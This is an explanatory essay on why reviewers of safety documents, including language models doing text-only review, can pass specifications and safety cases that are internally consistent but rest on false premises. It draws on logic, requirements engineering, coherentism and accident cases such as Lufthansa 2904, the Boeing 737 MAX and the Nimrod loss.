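# Why AI reviewers pass safety documents that are consistent but wrong

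## What does an AI reviewer check in a safety document?

A safety document is a written account of why a system is safe enough to use. Engineers have written such documents about nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now write them about their products. The documents are long and take expertise to review, so developers and researchers have begun to give some of the work to language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which can read and criticise a long text in minutes. But a document can be entirely consistent and still be wrong about the system, and a reviewer that looks mainly for inconsistencies might pass it.

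### Specifications, safety cases and risk reports

Safety documents come in several forms. One is the specification, which states what a system must do and within what limits, such as how fast it must respond and which requests it must refuse. It also states what the builders may assume about the people and machines around the system. The engineers who will build the system or the customer who ordered it usually write the specification, and other engineers review it.

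*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the usual definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The paper dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and health services have since adopted them, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Many writers of safety cases draw the argument as a tree, using a notation defined in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smallest claims. Notes at the side record context and assumptions.

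The organisation that develops a system normally prepares its safety case and reviews it in-house, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) take this division of labour from Tim Kelly, whose work at the University of York supplied much of the method. They say people might want a machine to help because the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents.

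Risk reports are newer than safety cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose the name for a pilot document on Claude Opus 4 because it wanted to claim less than it would in a safety case. It gave its estimate of the existing risk without arguing that the risk had reached a level set in advance. In practice the two kinds of document differ less than this suggests. The chapter on sabotage by an AI model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists numbered claims with evidence under each, much as a safety case would.

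Much now depends on these documents. The version of Anthropic's self-imposed *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has a chapter on risk reports, including sections on redaction and selecting external reviewers. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. Yu and colleagues note that in older industries, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration promote safety cases as part of certification.

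Outside reviewers sometimes reject a developer's safety argument. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined this argument with access to some non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

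By August one of the reviewers was a language model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal message channels, documents and code, and had asked it whether a draft section of the next risk report misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The models in Yu and colleagues' experiments received much less: the text of the safety case, an explanation of the notation, a criterion to apply and sometimes a worked example. In this kind of text-only review, the reviewer sees the document and no other evidence about the system. It lacks ground truth, meaning facts that someone has established independently of the document, such as measurements, test results or incident records.

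### Consistency, completeness, clarity and correctness

Without ground truth, a reviewer can still check whether a document is consistent, complete and clear. A document is consistent if no two of its statements contradict each other. It is complete if it contains everything that its own contents require, such as a countermeasure for each hazard in the table and some support for each claim. Completeness can also mean that the table lists every hazard the system really poses, but nobody can establish that by reading the table. A document is clear if a competent reader can take each statement in only one way. SCSC gives the example of a requirement that a warning light "shall flash momentarily", which a British reader would take to mean a brief flash and an American reader a flash quite soon. It also warns against words such as "appropriate", "normal" and "timely", which mean almost nothing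 until the writer defines them.

A document is correct if its statements are true of the actual system and the place where people use it. Logic teachers also separate correctness from consistency. University of Minnesota Libraries' *Part Three*, from a textbook on reasoning, lists true premises separately from clarity and good logic among the qualities of a good argument. Here, a premise is a statement that a document relies on without deriving it from its other statements. When several parts of a document rely on the same premise, it is a shared premise, and those parts will agree with one another whether or not it is true. The document is then coherent, meaning it has no contradictions and its parts support one another, but it may still be entirely false.

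### An invented example

In an invented example, a clinic offers its patients a health-advice assistant, a program that answers written questions. If a message describes an emergency, a nurse must answer it within 15 minutes. The specification allots 1 minute to route the message to the nurses, 4 minutes for the queue, and 10 minutes for the nurse to answer.

1 + 4 + 10 = 15

The rest of the document assumes the same answer time of 10 minutes. The staffing plan uses it to set the number of nurses on each shift. The hazard table lists "emergency message answered late" as controlled because the total stays within the limit. The test plan calls for a simulated nurse who replies after 10 minutes.

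At night, however, the clinic's nurses take 90 minutes to answer.

1 + 4 + 90 = 95

A patient with chest pain at three in the morning waits more than an hour and a half, even though no sentence in the document conflicts with any other. The staffing plan, the hazard table and the test plan all repeat the specification's 10-minute figure, so their agreement with the specification doesn't independently confirm it.

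Suppose the mistake had instead been to allow 6 minutes for the queue. The total would be 17 minutes, over the stated limit of 15, and any careful reader could catch the contradiction without knowing anything about nurses' work. This error is 2 minutes and the other is 80, so how easy a mistake is to find in the text does not depend on its size or the harm it may do.

A good reviewer, human or machine, should ask about nights, since most people know that clinics have fewer staff then. But that question comes from general knowledge of clinics, and the answer (90 minutes, at this clinic) isn't in the document.

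### Verification and validation

The clinic could go wrong in two ways, and engineers have a term for checking for each. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one, given what people need from the system and the conditions in which they will use it.

To verify the assistant, the clinic's engineers would time it. Suppose messages reach the nurses within a minute and never wait more than four minutes in the queue. In the planned test, the simulated nurse replies after 10 minutes, so the total is at most 15 minutes and the assistant passes. It would pass at any hour, because the testers built the 10-minute reply into the test. To validate the specification, somebody would have to check how long real nurses take on every shift and notice that a 10-minute allowance does not suit this clinic.

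If the nurses count as part of the system, then a 90-minute answer breaches the specification, and verification should have caught it. This makes little practical difference, because someone has to measure how long the nurses take to answer whether the check is called verification or validation. Strict verification requires access to the system and validation requires access to the clinic, but a text-only review has neither. It compares sentences with other sentences, and perhaps with the reviewer's general knowledge, which can show the engineers what they need to measure.

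Yu and colleagues describe assurance cases, which include safety cases, as support for verifying that engineers have implemented the requirements correctly. By that description, a reviewer could do the whole job without checking whether the requirements rest on accurate assumptions about the environment where the system will run.

### The four stages of review

SCSC sets out four steps for the review, derived from Kelly: comprehension, well-formedness, expressive sufficiency, and criticism and defeat. The steps are in order of both necessity and difficulty. SCSC advises a reviewer to stop if one step goes badly, since there is little point in weighing an argument whose parts do not connect. The later steps require more knowledge of the subject, and the document's text alone is not enough to complete them.

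Comprehension means finding the argument by picking out the claims, the reasoning that links them, the assumptions, the context and the evidence. In a badly arranged case, this can take most of the reviewer's effort. SCSC calls this work "industrial archaeology" and complains that it leads to round after round of comments on presentation. The reviewer needs only the text to find what the document argues. The clinic's specification, for example, makes one claim about 15 minutes, with three allowances under it. But the reviewer can only guess at assumptions the writers left out, such as that nights are like days.

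At the well-formedness step, the reviewer looks for structural faults: circular arguments, unsupported claims, evidence with no clear purpose, and disconnected fragments. The reviewer can make these checks from the text alone, and SCSC expects that software could do some of them automatically. The clinic's document passes this step, but so would many bad documents, and a tidy structure can make a bad document more misleading. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its own guidance on the notation that poor use of it might give an "unrealistic impression of rigour".

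Expressive sufficiency means that the writers have spelled out enough for a reader to follow them. For instance, they may need to specify whether "answer" means that the nurse has opened the message or that the patient has received advice. A reviewer can tell from the text that a definition is missing, but only the writers can supply it. Once they have, this step is complete, but it doesn't catch false statements that are clearly worded. A figure such as "10 minutes" is precise enough to pass even if it is wrong.

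In the remaining check, criticism and defeat, the reviewer asks whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC notes that safety arguments are generally inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. It lists things to examine, including how much of the conclusion the evidence covers and how well the argument would survive a change in the evidence. The reviewer can do part of this from the text alone. If the slip that brings the total to 17 minutes wasn't caught earlier, the reviewer catches it here, because it makes the premises contradict the conclusion. Without knowing anything about the night shift, a sharp reader of the original version could also raise the serious objection that the allowances use up all 15 minutes, so a one-minute delay anywhere breaks the promise.

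The same list includes dependency. SCSC notes that two forms of evidence may start from "a common, flawed model of the system", in which case they provide weaker support than they seem to. In the clinic's case, if the staffing plan and the test plan both cite the specification for their 10-minute figure, a text-only reviewer can see that they share a model. The reviewer can't tell from the text whether that model is flawed, because that depends on the nurses.

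To defeat an argument, a reviewer needs a defeater, which is a reason or piece of evidence that undermines a claim if it holds. SCSC describes two kinds. A rebuttal is evidence for the opposite conclusion. If a safety case claims that a certain failure has never occurred, an incident report showing that it has is a rebuttal. In the clinic example, a log of night-time answers would be one too. An undercutting defeater doesn't dispute the premise, but challenges the step from the premise to the conclusion. For example, we might conclude that a driver doing 80 miles an hour is breaking the speed limit, but that doesn't follow if the car is on a private road. A reviewer with only the text can usefully think of defeaters of either kind, but cannot tell which of them hold. Raising them all doesn't solve the problem. As SCSC observes, some undercutting argument is always possible in theory, and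 a reviewer who pursues every one is asking for a certainty that no safety case can give.

SCSC then adds a step outside its list of four, in which the reviewer audits the evidence by checking that it exists and supports the claims. If the writers claim to have closed every hazard in the hazard log, the reviewer should open the log. Yu and colleagues based the instructions for their AI reviewers on the four listed steps and left out the audit, understandably, since the models had no evidence to examine. Even an audit can stop too soon. An auditor who asked the clinic for the evidence behind the 10 minutes might receive the staffing plan, find the figure in it, and sign off, even though only the record of actual answers could support the claim.

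In discussing the audit, SCSC also reminds reviewers that facts missing from a safety case may count against it. Anthropic's February risk report left out a fact of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since written that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. It added that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed other, similar problems.

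## What does consistency tell a reviewer about truth?

### Valid and sound arguments

The clinic's argument about answer times is valid but unsound. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If all three time allowances hold, the patient must have an answer within 15 minutes, so the argument is valid. But answers are slow at night, which makes one of the premises false.

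Anyone can check whether an argument is valid without knowing the subject. "All nurses are under 30; Florence is a nurse; so Florence is under 30" is valid, whoever Florence is. To check whether it is sound, someone has to find out how old nurses are. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, since Florence may be 25. This is one reason a bad safety argument can go unnoticed for years.

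The same distinction applies to the inductive arguments in most safety cases. A reader can judge from the text alone how strongly the premises would support the conclusion if they were true, but not whether the premises are true.

### The world, the specification and the requirement

Software engineers have a version of this distinction that separates premises about the world from premises about the machine. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), a paper on the part of software development that works out what a system is for. On her website, Zave sums up the paper by saying that, for requirements, "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". According to the pair's definitions, as given on the University of Waterloo course page *Terminology*, the environment is the portion of the real world relevant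 to the project, and the machine is the computer-based system that the project will build and connect to that environment.

The scheme has three parts. The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the environment. The specification, S, describes what the machine will do. The third part, W, contains facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The engineers' task is to find an S for which

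W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entail": if W and S are true, R must be true as well. S is narrower here than the clinic's specification, which is a document containing all three parts:

- R: a nurse answers every emergency message within 15 minutes.
- S: the program routes a message within 1 minute and never holds it in the queue for more than 4.
- W: a nurse answers within 10 minutes of the message leaving the queue.

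Under S, routing takes at most 1 minute and the queue at most 4. Under W, the time with the nurse is at most 10 minutes. The total is therefore at most 15 minutes, which is R. A reviewer can correctly confirm in a few seconds that R follows from S and W, but it would still follow if S and W were false descriptions of the clinic.

If W includes the night-time figure, the proof fails, because n can now reach 90. The scheme also shows that a better program wouldn't help, because to keep the promise when n is 90, the machine would have to deliver the message 75 minutes before the patient sent it (15 − 90 = −75). The clinic must either put more nurses on at night or promise less.

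*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as a restricted form of requirement, with enough information for programmers to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". This saves programmers from having to study the environment themselves, but it also means that if W is false, nobody who works from S has any reason to discover it.

Zave and Jackson also sort statements by grammatical mood. An indicative statement describes the environment as it is regardless of the machine, and an optative one describes it as people would like it to be. "A nurse will answer within 10 minutes" could be either. It belongs in W if it is a fact, but if it is a wish or an instruction, somebody still has to make it true. A reviewer can spot this ambiguity from the text alone, and it is worth raising because the clinic may have to look at what its nurses do to resolve it.

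Reviewers need to check consistency because, in classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement. Suppose the main text said "nurses always answer within 10 minutes" and an appendix said "at night the nurses take 90 minutes". A proof-checking program could then derive both the 15-minute promise and its opposite from W and S. So the entailment doesn't support the promise until someone has checked that the premises are consistent, and even then the promise is only as reliable as W.

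### A one-sided test

If two statements in a document contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and the reviewer knows this without checking anything outside the document. But a lack of contradictions doesn't show that the statements are true, because false statements can also agree with one another.

A contradiction is valuable evidence of error where ground truth is hard to get. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used contradictions to find mistakes in AI systems whose answers people cannot check, either because the system is better at the task than people are or because nobody knows the answer yet. They chose questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checked whether the system's answers were related in that way. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup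 must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can say which.

Fluri and colleagues found many inconsistencies with this method. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, should give a position without pawns or castling the same value however the board is turned. In 200,000 such positions, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), its valuations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. They also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the older GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a bail judge, refused a suspect bail but granted it when the experimenters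 made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

Those models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The reasoning behind the test still holds, because one inconsistency is enough to establish an error, and the tester can find it without knowing the correct answer. A reviewer of safety documents should use the same test wherever possible. If the summary of a safety case gives the number of hazards as 11 and the hazard table has 12, at least one of them is wrong.

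A document can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. As Fluri and colleagues put it, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". In their experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo was much more consistent about bail than about forecasts, probably because each suspect's record had so few entries that a simple rule could cover them all. They point out that this consistency did not make its decisions legally correct. A short safety document with only a few figures can be consistent for the same reason.

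Fluri and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Its large errors on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But large disagreements between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and a test of conditional probabilities showed no improvement. They call this a small bit of evidence, which seems fair, but it suggests that one can improve what a check measures without improving much else.

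People who write safety documents make repairs of this kind all the time. The version of the clinic's specification that allows 6 minutes for the queue adds up to 17 minutes, which contradicts the 15-minute limit. The contradiction shows that at least one of the three allowances or the limit has to change, but not which one. If the engineers had timed the queue and found that 6 minutes was correct, a writer in a hurry might still change it to 4. The document would then be consistent and pass its next review, but a false statement would have replaced a true one.

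A document reviewer is also in a weaker position than Fluri and colleagues, who could ask a model thousands of new questions whose answers could not be prepared in advance. A reviewer sees only the statements the writers chose, usually after the writers have edited them several times to make them consistent.

Reviewers also cannot check every combination of statements in a long document. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation about testing 138 beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. Even if checking each row took only as long as light takes to cross a proton, the whole table would take more than twenty billion years. Practical software uses much more efficient methods, and most contradictions in documents probably involve only two or three statements.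 Still, a reviewer who reports no contradiction in a 500-page safety case may have missed one.

### How much a pass changes the odds

A pass is reassuring only to the extent that bad documents fail more often than good ones. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Of 100 safety documents, 20 rest on a false premise and the other 80 are sound. The review passes 90% of the sound documents, which is 72. It rejects the other 8 because they are unclear or because the reviewer misreads them. It passes 85% of the unsound ones, which is 17, since only a few of the false premises happen to produce a visible contradiction. The unsound share of the documents that pass is

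17 / (72 + 17) = 17 / 89 = 19.1%

Before the review, 20% of the documents were wrong. The reviewer rejected 11 documents, 8 of which were correct, and the share of wrong documents among those that passed was less than one percentage point lower.

Now suppose that the reviewer has some way of testing premises and passes only 30% of the unsound documents, which is 6.

6 / (72 + 6) = 6 / 78 = 7.7%

The sound documents fare exactly as before. All of the gain comes from the unsound ones that no longer get through.

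A stricter reviewer is not necessarily a better one. If the original reviewer passed only half as many documents, 45% of the sound and 42.5% of the unsound, the unsound share of those passed would still be 19.1%, and it would send back 44 sound documents. A pass is stronger evidence of soundness when the pass rate for unsound documents is lower relative to the rate for sound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds that a document is unsound by the ratio of these two rates. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A ratio of 85/90 lowers them only to 0.236, while a ratio of 30/90 lowers them to 0.083. Calculating the ratio requires knowing from another source which documents were unsound, because counts of passes and failures are not enough.

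### The isolation objection

Philosophers have long disputed whether agreement among beliefs is ever enough to justify them. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent system of beliefs. Coherence requires more than consistency. "Joan is sitting", "2 + 2 = 4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday" are consistent, but none of them gives any reason to believe the others. In a coherent system, the beliefs also explain one another or make one another more probable. The clinic's staffing plan, hazard table and test plan all fit together, so its specification does well by this higher standard and would deserve our confidence if coherence were enough.

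The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the isolation objection to coherentism. Coherence is a relation among the beliefs inside a system, so if experience has no essential role, there is little reason to expect the system to match the world outside it. Even Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, worried that a system might count as justified while "utterly out of contact with the world" (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*).

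A related objection is that for any coherent system, there are others that are equally coherent but contradict it. Someone could write a contradictory set of documents for the clinic in an afternoon by allowing 5 minutes for the nurse and 9 for the queue, then changing the staffing plan, the hazard table and the test plan to match.

1 + 9 + 5 = 15

The new specification is as coherent as the old one, but they can't both be right about how long nurses take. A reviewer who has only the two texts has no good reason to prefer either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, as an objection to the theory that truth is coherence. The false statement "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

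BonJour replied that observation must feed into the system. Some beliefs come to us spontaneously, without our inferring them from anything. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, goes through BonJour's example of a red book on a desk. I find myself believing that the book is there. I also believe that the light is good and that such beliefs, formed in good light, are very likely to be true, so the book is probably there. Something outside the system causes the belief, and other beliefs in the system give me a reason to trust it. BonJour turned this into his Observation Requirement, which is roughly that a justified system of beliefs about the world must include the belief that a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true.

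BonJour later gave up the defence. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he concedes that if only the system itself specifies that observation takes place, any number of rival systems can contain the same specification. The philosopher Susan Haack had pressed him on this point. In *Reply to BonJour* (1997), she says that the Observation Requirement was ambiguous. It might require people to believe that some of their beliefs come from experience, which doesn't guarantee any contact with the world. Or it might require that some of their beliefs actually come from experience. That would guarantee contact, but justification would then no longer depend only on relations among beliefs, so the theory would no longer be coherentism.

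The same ambiguity affects safety documents. Suppose a reviewer complains that the 10-minute figure has no support, and the clinic adds, "We measured response times on all shifts, and none exceeded 10 minutes." The document is now much better if someone took those measurements, but the sentence would read the same if someone had copied it from an older specification. A text-only reviewer can insist on such a sentence but can't tell which of these happened. The reviewer is worse off here than BonJour's believer, who can at least look at the desk.

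Coherence still has value. BonJour continued to expect the right theory to have a large coherentist component, and Haack compares justification to a crossword puzzle, where an entry must fit both its clue and the entries that cross it. Text-only review is rather like checking a completed crossword without the clues. If two entries need different letters in the same square, at least one is wrong. If all the entries fit together, the solver may have found the right answers or just words that happen to fit.

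### What a language model already knows

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about hospitals, batteries, law and nearly everything else, and it can compare a document with what it has learned. This is a serious objection to the argument so far, which might seem to assume that the reviewer knows only logic. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, reports that validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field in which people will use the system. A model has a great deal of that knowledge, often in more fields than any one human reviewer.

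A model can Check a document against its background knowledge as well as for internal consistency. A false premise that agrees with everything else on the page may contradict something the model learned in training. This works best for general facts. Suppose a specification assumes that water boils at 100°C in a laboratory at an altitude of 3,000 metres, or that a lithium-ion battery gives its full capacity at −20°C. A reviewer with this knowledge should flag either assumption, even if the rest of the document is consistent with it. General knowledge also helps with unstated premises, such as that all of a clinic's patients can read English.

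General knowledge helps a reviewer much less with local facts. A reviewer can use it to ask about the night shift, but not to settle whether the nurses at one particular clinic take 12 minutes or 90, which is what the clinic needs to know. Many other facts are private. Before Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not worked on its contractor platforms, a reviewer who had read everything on the public internet could have asked whether they worked there, but could not have known the answer. Some facts, such as a supplier's change of components last month, are too new for the model to have learned. A model that can search the web may find a recent fact if somebody has published it, but then it is no longer doing a text-only review, and the clinic's log of night-time answers won't be on the web.

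A reviewer's background knowledge can also be wrong. A clinic that serves shift workers might really answer fastest at three in the morning, and a reviewer that rejected the figure as implausible would be rejecting a true premise. When a premise conflicts with something the reviewer has learned, at least one of the two is false, and finding out which may require checking with the clinic. So the reviewer should normally raise the objection as a question.

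How much this general knowledge improves a review depends on what the false premises are about. Most people who write safety documents are experts who know the general facts of their field, so they probably tend to correct false premises about those facts before the review starts. The remaining false premises are more likely to concern something the experts had no occasion to measure. Suppose that, of the 20 unsound documents in the earlier calculation, 5 rest on a false premise about general facts and 15 on one about local, private or new facts. A reviewer who catches all 5 and still passes 85% of the other 15 will pass about 13 unsound documents along with the 72 sound ones. The unsound share of passed documents falls from 19.1% to 15.0%. To lower it to 7.7%, the reviewer would have to reject at least 9 of the 15 documents whose false premises general knowledge cannot expose.

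## How have consistent specifications failed in practice?

Investigators have found false premises of this kind in real systems, including aircraft that expert engineers designed and regulators approved. Few of these cases are as simple as the invented clinic, because some of the crews also made mistakes and some of the documents had faults a careful reader could have caught.

### Lufthansa Flight 2904

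On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, out of 70 people on board. The aircraft was in working order. Its computers blocked two of its main means of stopping for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the ground, as the designers had specified.

Those two were the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift, and the thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the computers kept them locked until they detected signs of a landing. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions for unlocking them. The spoilers would extend if at least 6,300 kg pressed on the shock absorber of each main landing-gear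 leg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers would unlock only with that weight on both legs, regardless of wheel speed. The pilots could not override either lock.

The design relied on the premise that an aircraft on the runway will very soon either press hard on both landing gear legs or spin the wheels on both sides. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, this premise belongs to W, the facts about the world, and it is true on most landings. At Warsaw, the crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind had also shifted behind them, and when the wheels first touched, the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot had banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels came down first, 770 m along the runway.

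At that speed the wings were still supporting most of the aircraft's weight. The two legs together had to carry 12,600 kg, about a fifth of the landing weight of 58,884 kg, and the left leg did not register its share until the aircraft had travelled another 755 m. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but they could not extend until the weight was there. Wheel speed didn't release them any sooner. According to the commission, the tyres were probably riding on a film of water from the beginning. Its report describes the wheel brakes as independent of the 72-knot condition in one passage, but in another gives that condition as the reason they started about four seconds after the left leg registered.

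By the time both legs had registered, 1,275 m of runway remained. The aircraft went off the end at 72 knots, and the commission calculated that it would have needed about 310 m more to stop. That makes a stopping distance of 1,585 m from a ground speed of 154 knots. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so from the 170 knots at which the right wheels touched it would have been roughly

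1,585 × (170 / 154)² ≈ 1,930 m

If its stopping distance is counted from the 770 m mark, the aircraft would have stopped about 2,700 m along the 2,800 m runway. This rough estimate is probably optimistic, since it assumes equally good braking at a higher speed on a wet surface. But it suggests that the nine seconds may have decided the outcome.

Someone could have found the problem beforehand by calculating how much weight the wings still carry at the speeds the manual allowed. The manufacturer, Aérospatiale, did a similar analysis after the accident and confirmed why the left landing gear leg had registered so late. Pilots do land fast in windshear and bank into crosswinds, so the calculation did not require anyone to imagine a freak event.

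The commission, however, named the crew's decisions first among the causes. A cockpit display showed a tailwind well over the limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing after the wheels touched. The design features came second, along with a gap in the operations manual that a text-only reviewer might have noticed. The manual explained how to correct the landing distance for ice on the aircraft or a difference in air pressure, but not for the 20 extra knots it permitted.

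The accident report is itself inconsistent about the aircraft's speed at a height of 50 feet. It gives the speed as about 20 knots above the recommended speed in one place and about 30 knots above it in another. The second figure is right, because the flight recorder logged 158.8 knots and the recommended speed was 130.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX, the false premise was about pilots. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

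Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four assumptions behind the answer:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls.
- This would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
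- They would follow the emergency procedure that they had memorised in training.

Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A hazard's class determines the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and crew training, so all three depended on the same premise. Boeing then had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. A reviewer could have checked that work line by line and found no errors, even though the hazard belonged in a more serious class.

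Boeing also tested the premise, with pilots in a flight simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. In a real aircraft, a sensor fault would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but the test included none of these. Boeing repeated the evaluation after a decision in March 2016 to revise MCAS for lower speeds, and the class stayed the same. Like the clinic's test with a simulated nurse, Boeing's test left out the conditions that make people slow.

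Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high on the first aircraft and about 59 degrees too high on the second. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew used the switches that cut off the electric trim, as the emergency procedure requires, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the flight data were consistent with the switches being back on.

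A third crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on the flight just before the Lion Air crash. They cut off the trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return, then cut it off for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

A simulator session with a faulty sensor and every alarm it sets off could have shown that the premise was wrong. There had been earlier warnings that such sessions were necessary. In 1996, a team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, wrote that secondary warnings could make it hard for a crew to pick out the primary failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that the methods for validating how people respond to failures needed to improve.

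A reviewer who checked Boeing's assessment against the FAA's guidance might still have been misled. The two would have agreed because Boeing took its assumptions from that guidance, as it did for all its models. The relevant circular's passage on control forces reads, "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action". The reviewer might have counted the agreement as confirmation, although neither document was a measurement of what pilots do.

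This case is not a clean example either. FAA rules require alerts to be intelligible even when several occur at once, and the analysis has to take the crew's warning cues into account. A reviewer who knew those rules could have asked why the assessment mentioned no other alerts, though only a test could have answered the question. The NTSB report was also narrow in scope. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, and the crash investigations were still under way when it appeared.

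### The Nimrod safety case

A false premise can also do harm by persuading people that there is nothing to look for. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the fleet's safety case, finished about a year and a half before the fire, had missed the danger. The safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

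The premise was that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave found this assumption widespread among the people involved and concluded that it had fatally undermined the work. If analysts assume an aircraft is already safe, they only have to document that in the hazard analysis. Baber led the project team that analysed the hazards with the manufacturer, BAE Systems. According to Army Technology, he said the team had graded an explosion in the bay where the fire later broke out as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have been correct and would have led to further action.

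In fact the aircraft's layout was dangerous. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* describes a duct that carried hot air from the engines through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool, close to the fuel pipes. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that escaping fuel had probably touched an exposed part of the duct.

Thirty years without such a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a fleet has one every 40 years on average, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of none in 30 years is then e^(−30/40), or 47%. The aircraft also changed over that time. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by a safety consultancy, notes that the review traced the loss to design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989. Flights made before a modification provide little evidence about the risk it adds.

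Better evidence already existed. According to FlightGlobal, the RAF confirmed that flight tests of another Nimrod version had identified the risk in the mid-1980s and that nobody had taken corrective action on XV230's fleet. Earlier incidents should also have served as a warning, according to the review.

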